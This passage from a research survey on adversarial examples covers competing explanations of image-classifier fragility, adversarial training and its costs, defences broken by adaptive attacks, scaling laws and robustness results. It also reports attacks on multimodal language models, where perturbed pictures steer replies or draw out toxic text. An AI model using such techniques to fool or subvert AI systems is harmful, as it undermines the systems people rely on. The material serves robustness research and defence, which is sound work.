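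The linearity account is incomplete, however. Attacks with many small steps do clearly better than single-step attacks, which Salvatore and colleagues take as a sign that curvature matters too. Linearity also doesn't explain why a network's slopes point in directions that mean nothing to a person. If a linear model's weights traced the outline of a cat, for example, only perturbations that looked like cats would fool it easily.

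If linearity is the cause, it can be removed in principle. A deep network with a large enough hidden layer can approximate practically any function, including one that stays constant around each training picture and still gives different answers to different pictures, which a linear model cannot do. But training is not guaranteed to find such a function. Goodfellow and colleagues saw a tension between making networks easy to train and making them resist perturbation, and hoped that better training methods would eventually resolve it.

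### High-dimensional geometry

Other theorists attribute the susceptibility to the space of inputs. For example, all pictures with n values between 0 and 1 form a cube in n dimensions, and the plane where the average value is 0.5 cuts this cube in half. A random point in the cube typically lies about 0.29 from the plane in L2 distance, whatever n is. Two random points lie about √(n/6) apart, which is 23 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 158 for a colour picture 224 pixels square. As n grows, the distance to the plane becomes tiny compared with the distance between pictures.

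This is a case of concentration of measure. For any region that fills at least half the cube, the share of points lying further than ε from it is at most e^(−πε²), or 4% when ε is 1. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Justin Gilmer and others applied the idea to an artificial problem in which the data lie on concentric spheres, and found that even excellent classifiers had adversarial examples. Shafahi and others (2018) then proved a much more general result in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, give it in this form. Take any classifier that assigns less than half the cube to a certain class, and draw a picture from that class. The probability that the classifier either gets the picture wrong already or has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε of it is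 at least

1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

where U is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube. If the pictures of a class were spread evenly over the whole cube, U would be 1, and a perturbation of length 1 would then suffice for more than 99% of them. Nothing in the proof depends on how the classifier works, so no training method could help.

The conclusion depends on U. Most points in the cube look like static. Real pictures of a cat occupy only a small part of it, so their density there must be enormous. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how small that part is by fitting a box around the pictures of each class, with its sides aligned to the directions in which the pictures vary. They wrote the volume of the box as e^(−λn). For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 × 32 pixels, λ averaged 0.80, which makes U at least 10¹⁰⁶⁷. With a density that high, the theorem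 guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 28, and two random points in the cube are only 23 apart. At 96 × 96 pixels λ rose to 2.91, so the assumption fails by more as resolution increases. These values are rough because the seed collection has only 300 photographs per class, and the researchers had to add about a hundred altered copies of each to fit the box at all.

So the theorem leaves open whether adversarial examples are inevitable for natural pictures. Pal and others proved that a robust classifier can exist only if some class occupies an exponentially small volume, and that such a classifier does exist if the classes are also far enough apart. Nobody knows whether natural classes are far enough apart, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider this generally intractable to check.

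Instead, they measured the effect in practice by scaling the same pictures to four sizes, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400, and training separate networks at each size, with and without defences. For each network, they recorded the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool it on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each size, this figure fell from the smallest size to the largest by a factor of about 6 on photographs of food and more than 20 on AI-generated pictures. Forcing a particular wrong label also became easier, and the extra distortion it required compared with forcing any wrong label shrank.

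The number of values per picture rose 39-fold over the same range. If the L2 distance to the decision boundary had stayed constant, the mean squared change would have fallen 39-fold. It fell by less, so the L2 distance grew, even as the change to each pixel became harder to see. This fits the linear account, in which many tiny changes add up, and concentration of measure equally well. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from geometry and data or from the design of the networks.

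### A theorem about untrained convolutional networks

The design of the network is the subject of a theorem by Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*. "Most" refers to random draws of the weights. The theorem covers convolutional networks that

- have random weights, from the bell-curve distribution that designers commonly use before training starts;
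- sort inputs into two classes by the sign of a single score;
- have a fixed number of layers, whose width does not grow much from one layer to the next;
- use smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU but includes smoothed versions of it.

For any given input with values between −1 and 1, a single gradient step of bounded length flips the answer of a large enough network of this kind with at least 95% probability. If most of the input's d values are not close to zero, the step's length is on the order of the input's length divided by √d. For a picture with 150,528 values, that is 1/388 of the picture's length, multiplied by a constant that depends on the network's depth and activation function. No method could succeed with a substantially shorter step in general, because even a random linear classifier requires a step of that order.

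In outline, the proof shows that it is very likely that the score at the given input is at most some constant a, the gradient there has a length of at least C, and the gradient changes by no more than C/3 anywhere within a distance of 2a/C. Moving downhill for that distance therefore lowers the score by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the score changes sign. The limit on how much the gradient changes is local linearity, which Goodfellow and colleagues had assumed and which Daniely and Mehalel prove for these networks.

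Earlier theorems had established the same for random fully connected networks, including ones with ReLU. Together, these results show that a network can be fragile without any training data. But they do not cover trained networks, because training may change the weights in any way. An untrained network also has not learned any correct answers that a perturbation could change. The theorems therefore leave open whether training can remove the fragility a network starts with.

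### Useful patterns that people do not see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and others attributed more of this susceptibility to the data. They argued that pictures contain patterns, called non-robust features, that predict the label but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any predictive pattern, whether or not people can see it.

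Their best-known experiment works as follows.

1. Take a training picture, say of a dog, and perturb it until a standard network labels it "cat". A person still sees a dog.
2. Give the picture the label "cat" and do the same with the rest of the training set, so that every label fits the perturbation and looks wrong to a person.
3. Train a new network from scratch on these mislabelled pictures only.
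4. Test the new network on ordinary, unaltered pictures with their true labels.

The new network classifies ordinary pictures correctly far more often than its seemingly wrong training labels would suggest. Nothing a person could see in the training set linked the label "cat" to cats, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that real pictures of cats also contain. This also explains why perturbations transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar pictures would learn the same patterns.

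The explanation that networks rely on hidden patterns in the data doesn't predict which perturbations will work or identify the patterns. Salvatore and colleagues object that adversarially trained networks do more than ignore certain patterns, because the whole region of inputs they assign to a class also becomes narrower. *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) compared networks fitted to predict human brain responses and found that one-step perturbations made for one standard network often had little effect on another. If the weakness lay only in patterns that all the networks had learned from the data, these perturbations should have transferred better.

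On this account, training can remove the weakness by discouraging the network from using fragile patterns. But those patterns help predict the label, so a network that stops using them will lose some accuracy on ordinary pictures unless it learns sturdier patterns to replace them.

### Features that share directions

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, answer Ilyas and others with a different mechanism. Each layer of a network turns the picture into a list of numbers, and many researchers think that a feature such as "fur" or "wheel" corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. A layer with 20 numbers has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. It can represent more features than that if their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. If feature i is present with strength aᵢ and has direction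 vᵢ, of length 1, then the reading for feature j is

aⱼ + the sum over all other features i of aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

A feature's reading includes interference, which is the sum of the contributions from other features that overlap with it. On ordinary inputs the interference stays small because few features are present at once. Suppose a feature overlaps with 80 others by 0.05 each. If two of the others are fully present, they shift its reading by 0.1, which the network can learn to ignore. An attacker who raises all 80 by 0.2 shifts the reading by 0.8, almost as much as if the feature itself were present.

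Gorton and Lewis tested this on a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and tries to reconstruct them. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature appeared, since the network can pack rare features more tightly. They trained 30 networks, ranging from one in which every feature was always present to one in which each appeared a tenth of the time. They perturbed the inputs by 10% of their average length. The more features a network had packed into each hidden unit, the more the perturbation damaged its reconstruction. With a second type of attack, the correlation was about 0.99. The one exception was a dip in vulnerability where the networks arranged features in opposite pairs.

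They also tested whether robustness affects superposition. Adversarial training made the toy networks pack fewer features into each unit, and in the pair they compared closely, the standard network had twice as much interference as the robust one. So in the toy networks, superposition and robustness each affect the other.

In a real network, Gorton and Lewis could show only one direction of the link, from robustness to superposition. They used four ResNet18 models that others had trained on ImageNet, one in the standard way and three adversarially with increasing perturbation budgets. To estimate superposition, they used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a few entries in a long list of learned features. The autoencoders rebuilt the activity of the more robust models more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as less superposition. Attacks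 also activated more features, as the theory predicts. In the last stage of the network, an ordinary picture activated 126 features on average, and a picture attacked with projected gradient descent activated 351.

The experiment therefore shows that adversarial training lowers an indirect measure of superposition in ResNet18. Nobody can lower superposition directly in a real network, so the experiment could not test whether doing so would make ResNet18 robust. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge this, and that there may be other causes. Adversarial training also changes much else about a network, and some of those other changes could make its activity easier to reconstruct.

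Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing whether the cause can be removed in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They invented a task in which each input holds some evidence for every class and the right answer is the class with the most evidence, so they could compute the true answer after any perturbation, which is impossible with photographs. When the network had as many hidden units as classes, it gave each class its own direction, and 1,000 attempts at each limit on perturbation size produced no adversarial examples. Any perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the true answer. With only two hidden units, robust accuracy was 76% for four classes and 11% for eight.

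The theory also predicts that an attack that makes a network mistake a truck for a car will raise or lower the scores of uninvolved classes, such as "ship" and "horse", by amounts that depend on how the class directions overlap. Stevinson and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 image classifiers by narrowing the layer just before the final scores. With two units in that layer, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89, but accuracy on ordinary pictures was only 59%. With ten units, one per class, accuracy was 89% and the correlation was 0.16. So overlap between class directions explains the attacks well in a network too inaccurate to be useful, but poorly in a more accurate one. Overlap in earlier layers might explain more, but the features there have no known labels to check against. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause the weakness but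 is not necessary for it.

If superposition is the main cause, removing it means giving every feature its own direction. That was easy in a task with a few classes. A network that recognises thousands of textures, parts and objects would have to be much larger or represent far fewer features. Gorton and Lewis call this trade-off between robustness and capacity unavoidable.

### Oversized class regions

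Salvatore and colleagues argue that deep networks are susceptible because the region that a network confidently assigns to each class is so large. To sample this region, they start with random noise and change it step by step until the network is more than 90% confident that it belongs to the class. They then use two measures to estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy.

The participation ratio starts from the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal directions and equals

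(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

This measure of dimension is 1 if all the variation lies along one line, and equals the number of dimensions if the variation is equal in all of them. The two-nearest-neighbour estimate uses the distances from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In high dimensions these two distances are almost equal, so a ratio close to 1 indicates a high dimension. For large sets this estimate gives only a lower limit.

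| CIFAR-10, one class | Participation ratio | Two-nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures | about 10 | about 20 |
| Confident region of a standard network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Confident region of the most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |

The comparison of 3,060 dimensions with about 20 therefore mixes two measures, though the gap is very large on either one. Across 18 networks, Salvatore and colleagues found that the confident region's dimension falls as robust accuracy rises, and that the region lies farther from a random point as its dimension falls. A few samples look like a horse, a dog or a deer instead of static, but only in the most robust networks and for the classes with the lowest dimension.

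To explain why high dimension should bring the region close, they model it as an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared L2 distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root-mean-square length of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. Each dimension that the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6, because the point and the ellipsoid's centre differ by that much on average, squared, along any one axis. The second term is the remaining gap within the dimensions that the ellipsoid does have. In their simulation with D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a thin ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

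In ordinary distance, that is a fall from about 22 to about 7. A perturbation that changes every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by the full 8/255 has an L2 length of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.7. So even the closest ellipsoid in the simulation is four times too far away for the attacks it is meant to explain. The formula, which treats the ellipsoid as a sphere, gives about 3.3 for the same semi-axes, which is still too far. Real confident regions come much closer than either figure, and their measured distance falls towards zero as their dimension rises. The model explains this trend but not the size of the perturbations. An ellipsoid is a single smooth lump, whereas a network's region may wind through the space and so come closer to every point in it.

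There is also reason to doubt that dimension is the cause. The samples start as random noise, and in a fragile network they need to change very little before the network classifies them with high confidence. They are therefore still almost pure noise, and a million pictures of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. The figure of 3,060 may reflect little more than the fact that a small change can move any noise picture into any class, which is the fragility that dimension is supposed to explain.

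The 90% threshold is also a problem because robust networks are typically only 60 to 70% confident even on pictures they classify correctly. Dividing all of a network's scores by a constant greater than 1 would shrink its confident region without changing its answers or its robustness.

Salvatore and colleagues are more hopeful than researchers who attribute the susceptibility to concentration of measure. Changing the number of pixels in an image changes the task, but training can change the shape of a class region, and adversarial training already does. If Salvatore and colleagues are right, the cause can be removed, though the class regions of the best networks still have about 25 times the dimension of natural images, as measured by the participation ratio.

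### Whether CLIP is any different

All these accounts rest largely on classifiers trained with a fixed list of labels, so the weakness might come from that kind of training. CLIP offers a comparison because OpenAI trained it to match pictures with their captions instead, using a very large collection from the web. It can classify a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat".

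Salvatore and colleagues found no improvement. At CLIP's normal image size of 150,528 values, the set of inputs that it matched strongly with "a photo of a bedroom" had a participation ratio above 135,000, compared with about 20 for real photographs. A string of random letters gave much the same result. The samples looked like static, even though they had to match the text twice as strongly as a natural photograph usually matches a simple caption.

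Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked a classifier built on CLIP and three standard networks, MobileNet, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet. Without defences, the CLIP classifier was fooled by the smallest perturbation in nine of the twelve combinations of dataset and image size. On food pictures at 64 × 64, the mean squared change needed to fool it was about a third of that needed for the others. At 400 × 400, it did slightly better than MobileNet and worse than the other two. The comparison is not quite even, because they retrained the standard networks on the new pictures but kept CLIP's weights fixed and trained only a small classifier on top. Still, these results provide no evidence that CLIP's broader training set, or its use of captions in place of labels, removes the weakness.

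### What human vision can tell us

Perturbations within 8/255 rarely stop people from recognising a cat. If this is right, it counts against the strictest reading of the geometric theorems, because they apply to every way of classifying images, including a person's, and human vision would be a counterexample. It would also mean that good recognition doesn't require the fragile patterns described by Ilyas and others.

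The evidence for human robustness is weaker than it looks. Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's visual system, so people have been tested only on perturbations made for other systems, which would count as a weak test of a network. McNeal and Ratan Murty found that perturbations made for one standard network often fail on other standard ones, so it is not surprising that such perturbations fail on people.

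Perturbations made for robust networks are more informative than those made for standard ones. McNeal and Ratan Murty fitted networks to brain scans of four people who had looked at 1,000 photographs, to predict the responses of areas that react to faces, bodies and places. The standard networks predicted these responses well, but perturbations too small for people to notice could change the predictions drastically. The adversarially trained networks predicted about as well and were much more stable. Perturbations made for them also transferred to other networks and changed the pictures in ways that made sense to a person. McNeal and Ratan Murty suggest that these perturbations follow directions that the brain uses, but they have not tested this by showing the altered pictures to people in a scanner.

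People are also susceptible to adversarial images. Gaziv and others (2023) used them to change how people responded to pictures, and the small human study on CIFAR-10 found that some attacked pictures no longer fitted their labels. The weakness thus seems to be a matter of degree, since standard networks respond to much smaller changes than people do, and to changes that have no meaning for us.

### Which explanations compete

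Three of these accounts describe the same fact at different levels. Linearity describes how the output responds to changes around a single picture. Superposition offers a reason that so many unrelated directions affect the output there. Stevinson and colleagues present their work as a refinement of the linear account, because linearity lets an attacker follow the gradient and the overlaps between features determine the gradient's direction. The account based on oversized class regions describes the same sensitivity across the whole input space. If a short step from any point can reach any class, every class must come close to every point. Evidence for one of these accounts is therefore not evidence against the other two.

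Researchers disagree about where the fragile directions come from. Ilyas and others trace them to patterns in the data, whereas Gorton and Lewis trace them to the network having too little room for its features. The experiment with mislabelled pictures does not settle this, because Gorton and Lewis can reply that the perturbations activated mixtures of useful features and that the new network learned from those. Giving a network more room while keeping its data the same would test the two explanations, because the weakness should fade if crowding causes it and persist if the data do. Stevinson and colleagues did this in their invented task, where crowding was the cause. Nobody has managed it with photographs, where the number of features is unknown and seems to grow with the size of the network.

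Only the concentration theorems would make the weakness permanent for every classifier, and real images do not satisfy their assumptions. The other accounts allow a robust network, but it would be less accurate on ordinary inputs, larger or harder to train. It may also need more data. Schmidt and others (2018) proved that in a simple model, where each class follows a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, learning a robust classifier takes more examples than learning an ordinary one, by a factor that grows with √d. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55. The model is far simpler than real photographs, so 55 is not an estimate of how much more data they would require, but the result shows how a network could have ample data for accuracy and far too little for robustness.

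## How far training has reduced the weakness

The simple model of Schmidt and others suggests that a robust classifier needs far more data than an ordinary one. If so, more data and computation should help, and they have, up to a point. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, the best robust accuracy rose from 46% in 2017 to about 66% in late 2020 and 75% in 2024. Nearly all of that gain came from adversarial training.

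### One training step and its cost

Adversarial training tries to solve the min-max problem posed by Mądry and colleagues: find the weights that minimise the average of the maximum loss that a perturbation within the budget can cause. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a deep network, so the trainer uses the worst perturbation that a short attack finds and adjusts the weights as if that perturbation were a fixed part of the image. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the attack finds the true maximum, because the slope of the maximum loss with respect to the weights equals the slope of the loss at that perturbation. Otherwise, the adjustment is only approximately right.

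With the settings that Bartoldson and colleagues used, one step goes like this.

1. Take a batch of 1,024 or 2,048 pictures and run the network on them unaltered.
2. Hold the weights fixed and attack each picture with ten steps of projected gradient descent.
3. Run the network on both versions of each picture and compute the loss.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and adjust the weights.

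Bartoldson and colleagues measured computation in forward passes, each a single run of the network from picture to scores. An ordinary training step takes the equivalent of about three, one for the forward pass itself and about two for the backward pass. An attack step takes about two, because its backward pass computes slopes for the picture but not for the weights and so takes only about one. Ten attack steps therefore take 20. The initial run on the unaltered picture adds one, the two runs in step 3 add two, and the final backward pass adds four because it covers both versions. The total is 27, nine times as much computation as an ordinary training step.

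Training takes less computation if it attacks with a single gradient-sign step, which by the same count reduces the forward passes from 27 to nine. But training may then collapse without any visible sign. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) describes a network trained this way on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 12/255, that classified 80% of unaltered pictures correctly but none under AutoAttack. It had become resistant only to the one-step attack. A network trained with a modified one-step method avoided the collapse and classified 32% correctly under AutoAttack.

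### The price in ordinary accuracy

Zhang and others (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a network's robust error into two parts. One is its ordinary error. The other is the share of pictures that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. Their training loss, known as TRADES, treats the two separately:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) )

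Here f(x) stands for the network's confidences, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of confidences are identical and grows as they differ. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered pictures. The second penalises any change in the answer under attack, whether or not the original answer was right. Setting β to zero gives ordinary training. When β is very large, training favours a network that gives every picture the same confidences, which makes it immune to attack but useless for telling pictures apart. Bartoldson and colleagues set β to 5.

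Papers on robust networks usually compare them with earlier robust ones, so they seldom report how much accuracy on unaltered pictures was lost in making them robust. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 robust networks on four of RobustBench's leaderboards with ordinarily trained ones. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks average 93.65% on unaltered pictures, while the best ordinary network reaches 99.50%, so the robust ones make about thirteen times as many errors. Some of that gap comes from the older designs that robustness researchers favour. Where Bunzel could find an ordinary network of exactly the same design, the average loss was 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The accuracy figures for ordinary networks are rough because they come from published papers whose training recipes differ.

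More data may not entirely remove the trade-off between robustness and accuracy on unperturbed inputs. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) shows that, in a simple mathematical model, adversarial pretraining can lower this accuracy even with unlimited data.

### The defences that broke

Adversarial training took a lot of computation and only partly worked, so by 2017 researchers were proposing many alternatives, most of which were later broken. Carlini and Wagner defeated ten methods of detecting adversarial examples that year. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at one leading conference, excluding those with certificates. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker, and they broke six of these completely and one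 partly. The other two were forms of adversarial training.

Some defences passed the picture through an operation with no useful gradient, such as rounding the pixel values to a few levels. The attackers ran this operation as usual on the forward pass, but calculated the gradient as if the operation left the picture unchanged, which was nearly true. Other defences altered the picture at random, for instance by cropping and rescaling it, so the gradient was different each time. The attackers averaged the gradient over many of these random alterations.

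The inventors of these defences had mostly tested them with attacks designed for undefended networks. Since then, researchers have expected new defences to be tested with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of how the defence works. It is hard to design a good adaptive attack against one's own defence. Tramèr and others (2020) broke thirteen more defences whose inventors had tried to do so.

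The maintainers of RobustBench rely mainly on AutoAttack and restrict the kinds of network they accept because nobody can standardise an adaptive attack, which differs for every defence. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a testing program that screens each network for masked gradients before the main attacks, partly by checking whether white-box and black-box attacks give suspiciously different results.

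### Livermore's scaling laws

Adversarial training held up in these tests, but how much more it could improve robustness with more resources remained an open question. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had a practical interest in the answer because it works on the safety of machine-learning models for stockpile surveillance, among other fields. Brian Bartoldson told the laboratory's own writers that it was unclear whether scale helped at all, because a larger model might have more vulnerabilities.

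Bartoldson and colleagues trained convolutional networks of a design called WideResNet in eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so they used image generators to produce up to 100 million new ones at each of seven quality settings. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is zero for a perfect match. FID ranged from 35.54 to 1.65 across the settings. They did 238 training runs in total.

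To these results they fitted a formula for the loss:

loss = A / N^α + B(1 + FID)^ζ / D^β + E(1 + FID)^η

N is the number of weights and D the number of training pictures. The other letters are constants estimated from the runs (this β is unrelated to the one in TRADES). The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow, but the third depends on neither. The third term is 0.56 for one of the better generators, which has an FID of 1.76, and would be 0.48 if the generated pictures were perfect.

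The formula implied that network size and data should grow at about the same rate, and that the previous record-holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore trained a smaller network, with 79 million weights, on more pictures. It reached 71.59% robust accuracy, against 70.69% for the previous record-holder, which had 267 million weights and used the same amount of training computation. Their largest run used 500 million generated pictures and reached 73.71% robust accuracy, with 93.68% accuracy on unaltered pictures.

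Bartoldson and colleagues converted loss into accuracy and found that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited computation and perfect generated pictures. Reaching human performance, which they also estimate at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is several hundred million times the computation used to set their own record, and would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors then used to train the largest AI models.

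These two figures are less trustworthy than the rest. The formula correctly predicted the loss for generators left out of the fit, but those runs were of ordinary size, and 10³⁰ is far beyond anything it was checked against. It also assumes a fixed training method and network design, so it can't be used to predict the results of a different recipe. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress will have to come from better algorithms and designs, and the formula is good evidence that enlarging the 2024 recipe is not a practical alternative.

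### What people saw in the attacked pictures

A ceiling below 100% might be an artefact of the formula, so Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, labelled the attacked versions and marked each answer as high or low confidence. The three people then labelled the same pictures without the perturbations.

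On the attacked pictures that the network got wrong, people were right about 64% of the time, some 25 points less than on unaltered pictures, and GPT-4 was right 44% of the time. If people would have correctly labelled all 7,371 pictures that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, hence the estimate that about 10% of attacked pictures no longer fit their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues also used a stricter count, in which a picture was valid if two of the four judges got it right, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this count 727 pictures were invalid, or 7% of the whole set. In 39% of those, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the attack had in effect drawn a different animal or vehicle. Without the 727, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49%.

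Three people are enough to establish that such pictures exist, and anyone can look at the published examples, but three are too few to estimate their share reliably. The judges also belonged to the team and knew the study's purpose. They mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered versions, since a picture 32 pixels wide is often hard to make out, so part of the 10% has nothing to do with the attack. The close match between a predicted ceiling near 90% and a human score of 90.46% may therefore be partly luck. The share does not carry over to other tests, because it depends on the resolution, the perturbation budget and the network attacked. Perturbations made for robust networks are the most likely to mislead people.

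A larger study by Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, suggests that robustness does not make networks see roughly as people do. The study used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet networks disagreed, with one answering "lion", for example, and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. The four networks tested matched people's choices 49 to 51% of the time, no better than chance.

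That figure means only that people did not consistently favour any of the four networks. When two networks always disagree and a person must side with one of them, the pair's average agreement is always 50%. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67% of the time, whereas people agreed with one another 81% of the time. The gap would be smaller on ordinary photographs, because Reznik and colleagues chose the pictures to be contentious, but it shows that a network can resist small perturbations and still draw its boundaries where people would not.

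### The records since 2024

The model with the highest CIFAR-10 robust accuracy on RobustBench is still built on the Livermore network. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) added an operation to the trained network without retraining it. The operation replaces a value inside the network with its average over the training set whenever the two are close, on the theory that small variations around the average carry little information but can help an attacker. Robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 75.28%, with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures. The operation has a slope of zero near the average, much like the rounding defences of 2018. AutoAttack includes one attack that needs no gradients, which gives some protection against a false result, but a better attack could erase a gain as small as 1.6 points.

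Scaling up has helped more on ImageNet. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a very large network on more than a billion captioned pictures from the web. To reduce the computation, they shrank most of the pictures to 84 pixels across and used attacks of only two or three steps. Wang and colleagues report that the network beat the previous record by 11.4 points. Its result is also well above the best ImageNet entry that Bunzel found on RobustBench.

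| Test and budget | Network | Unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | the same, modified by Amini and colleagues | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes), 8/255 | Amini and colleagues | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Amini and colleagues | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Wang and colleagues | 83.9% | 71.0% |

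The ImageNet budget is half the size of the others, so its figures are better than they would be at 8/255. The drop from ten classes to a hundred suggests that CIFAR-10 is not typical. On unaltered pictures, the network of Wang and colleagues is more accurate than the median ordinary ImageNet network in Bunzel's comparison (82.6%), but seven points less accurate than the best one.

All these records date from 2024, and RobustBench had no newer entry when Bunzel surveyed it in July 2026. Research has continued, but mostly on small networks, where comparing a new method with old ones takes little compute. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) lists a defence published that year which gets 48 to 50% on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attacks, using a WideResNet much smaller than Livermore's. Liu, Liang and colleagues, who use the same small design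 in *AdaGAT* (2025), describe progress on robustness as limited and credit much of the recent advance to methods that learn from large pretrained networks. The leaderboard alone doesn't show whether progress has stalled because the method is near its limit or because few groups want to pay for another record on a set of tiny images.

### Whether ordinary data are enough

Most networks in use have never had adversarial training, and many people assume that training on enough ordinary pictures will make them robust anyway. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on 36 networks whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures. They measured how often a disturbance made each network misclassify a picture it had previously got right. The disturbances included colour shifts, overlaid geometric patterns,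 blur, noise and changes of artistic style.

Each tenfold increase in data went with a fall of 3.2 percentage points in this failure rate. The line fitted by Zimmerli and colleagues falls from about 36% to 23% over the whole range. But the networks trained on more data were usually larger too. When the effects of data and network size were separated, tenfold more data was associated with a fall of only 0.46 points, and a tenfold larger network with a fall of 12.5. The choice of pictures seemed to matter more than their number. The best network, DINOv2-G, failed 10.3% of the time after training on 142 million selected pictures, while other networks trained on about 155 times as many did slightly worse.

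Differences in design could explain some of the pattern, since nobody assigned data and sizes to these networks at random. Zimmerli and colleagues also tested large, visible disturbances that were not tailored to the network, and ran no gradient attacks. The standard networks in earlier studies have almost no resistance to gradient attacks, however they were trained. The result does not conflict with Livermore's, where more data helped because every picture was attacked during training.

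### Models that take pictures and text

Large multimodal models answer questions about pictures in ordinary language. Many combine a vision network, often CLIP, which turns the picture into lists of numbers, with a language model that processes those numbers along with the user's words. An attacker perturbs the picture to raise the loss on the correct reply or to lower the loss on a reply the attacker has chosen. CLIP is as fragile as other networks, so the combined model is likely to be fragile too.

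In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, an openly available model that uses CLIP, on writing captions and answering questions about pictures. Strong attacks at perturbation budgets up to 8/255 brought its performance close to zero.

Adversarial training of the whole model with CLIP as its vision network made it worse on both attacked and unaltered pictures, apparently because the language model cannot recover what a fragile vision network has already lost. Replacing CLIP with the adversarially trained networks of Wang and colleagues worked much better. Average accuracy on questions under attack was 11.7 percentage points higher than with earlier robust replacements for CLIP, and adversarial training of the whole model then added another 4.3 points. Robust vision networks trained on ImageNet alone were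 less useful, which suggests that the captions in the larger collection mattered as well as its size. The more robust models also produced much less toxic text when Malik and colleagues paired perturbed pictures with harmful requests, although they had not been trained against such attacks.

Malik and colleagues raised a model's performance under attack to about the level of the robust models without retraining it, by applying strong random transformations to each picture before the model received it. The attacker in this test had the model's weights but did not know about the transformations. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues defeated randomised defences of this kind by averaging over the random draws, so the improvement should not be counted on against an attacker who knows about the transformations.

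LLaVA-1.5 is a small model from 2023, so its results cannot be assumed to hold for the largest commercial models of 2026. Developers keep the weights of those models private, which prevents outsiders from running a direct gradient attack but not from transferring a perturbation from an open model. Size alone is a poor reason to expect robustness, because the gains measured so far have depended on attacking the vision network during training.

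## What can be proved about a network, and for how large a perturbation

The best CIFAR-10 network has a measured robust accuracy of about 75% against perturbations of up to 8/255, but this is only an upper bound because it comes from attacks, which can miss perturbations that would succeed. Certificates give a lower bound called certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and for which a certificate proves that no perturbation within the size limit changes the classification.

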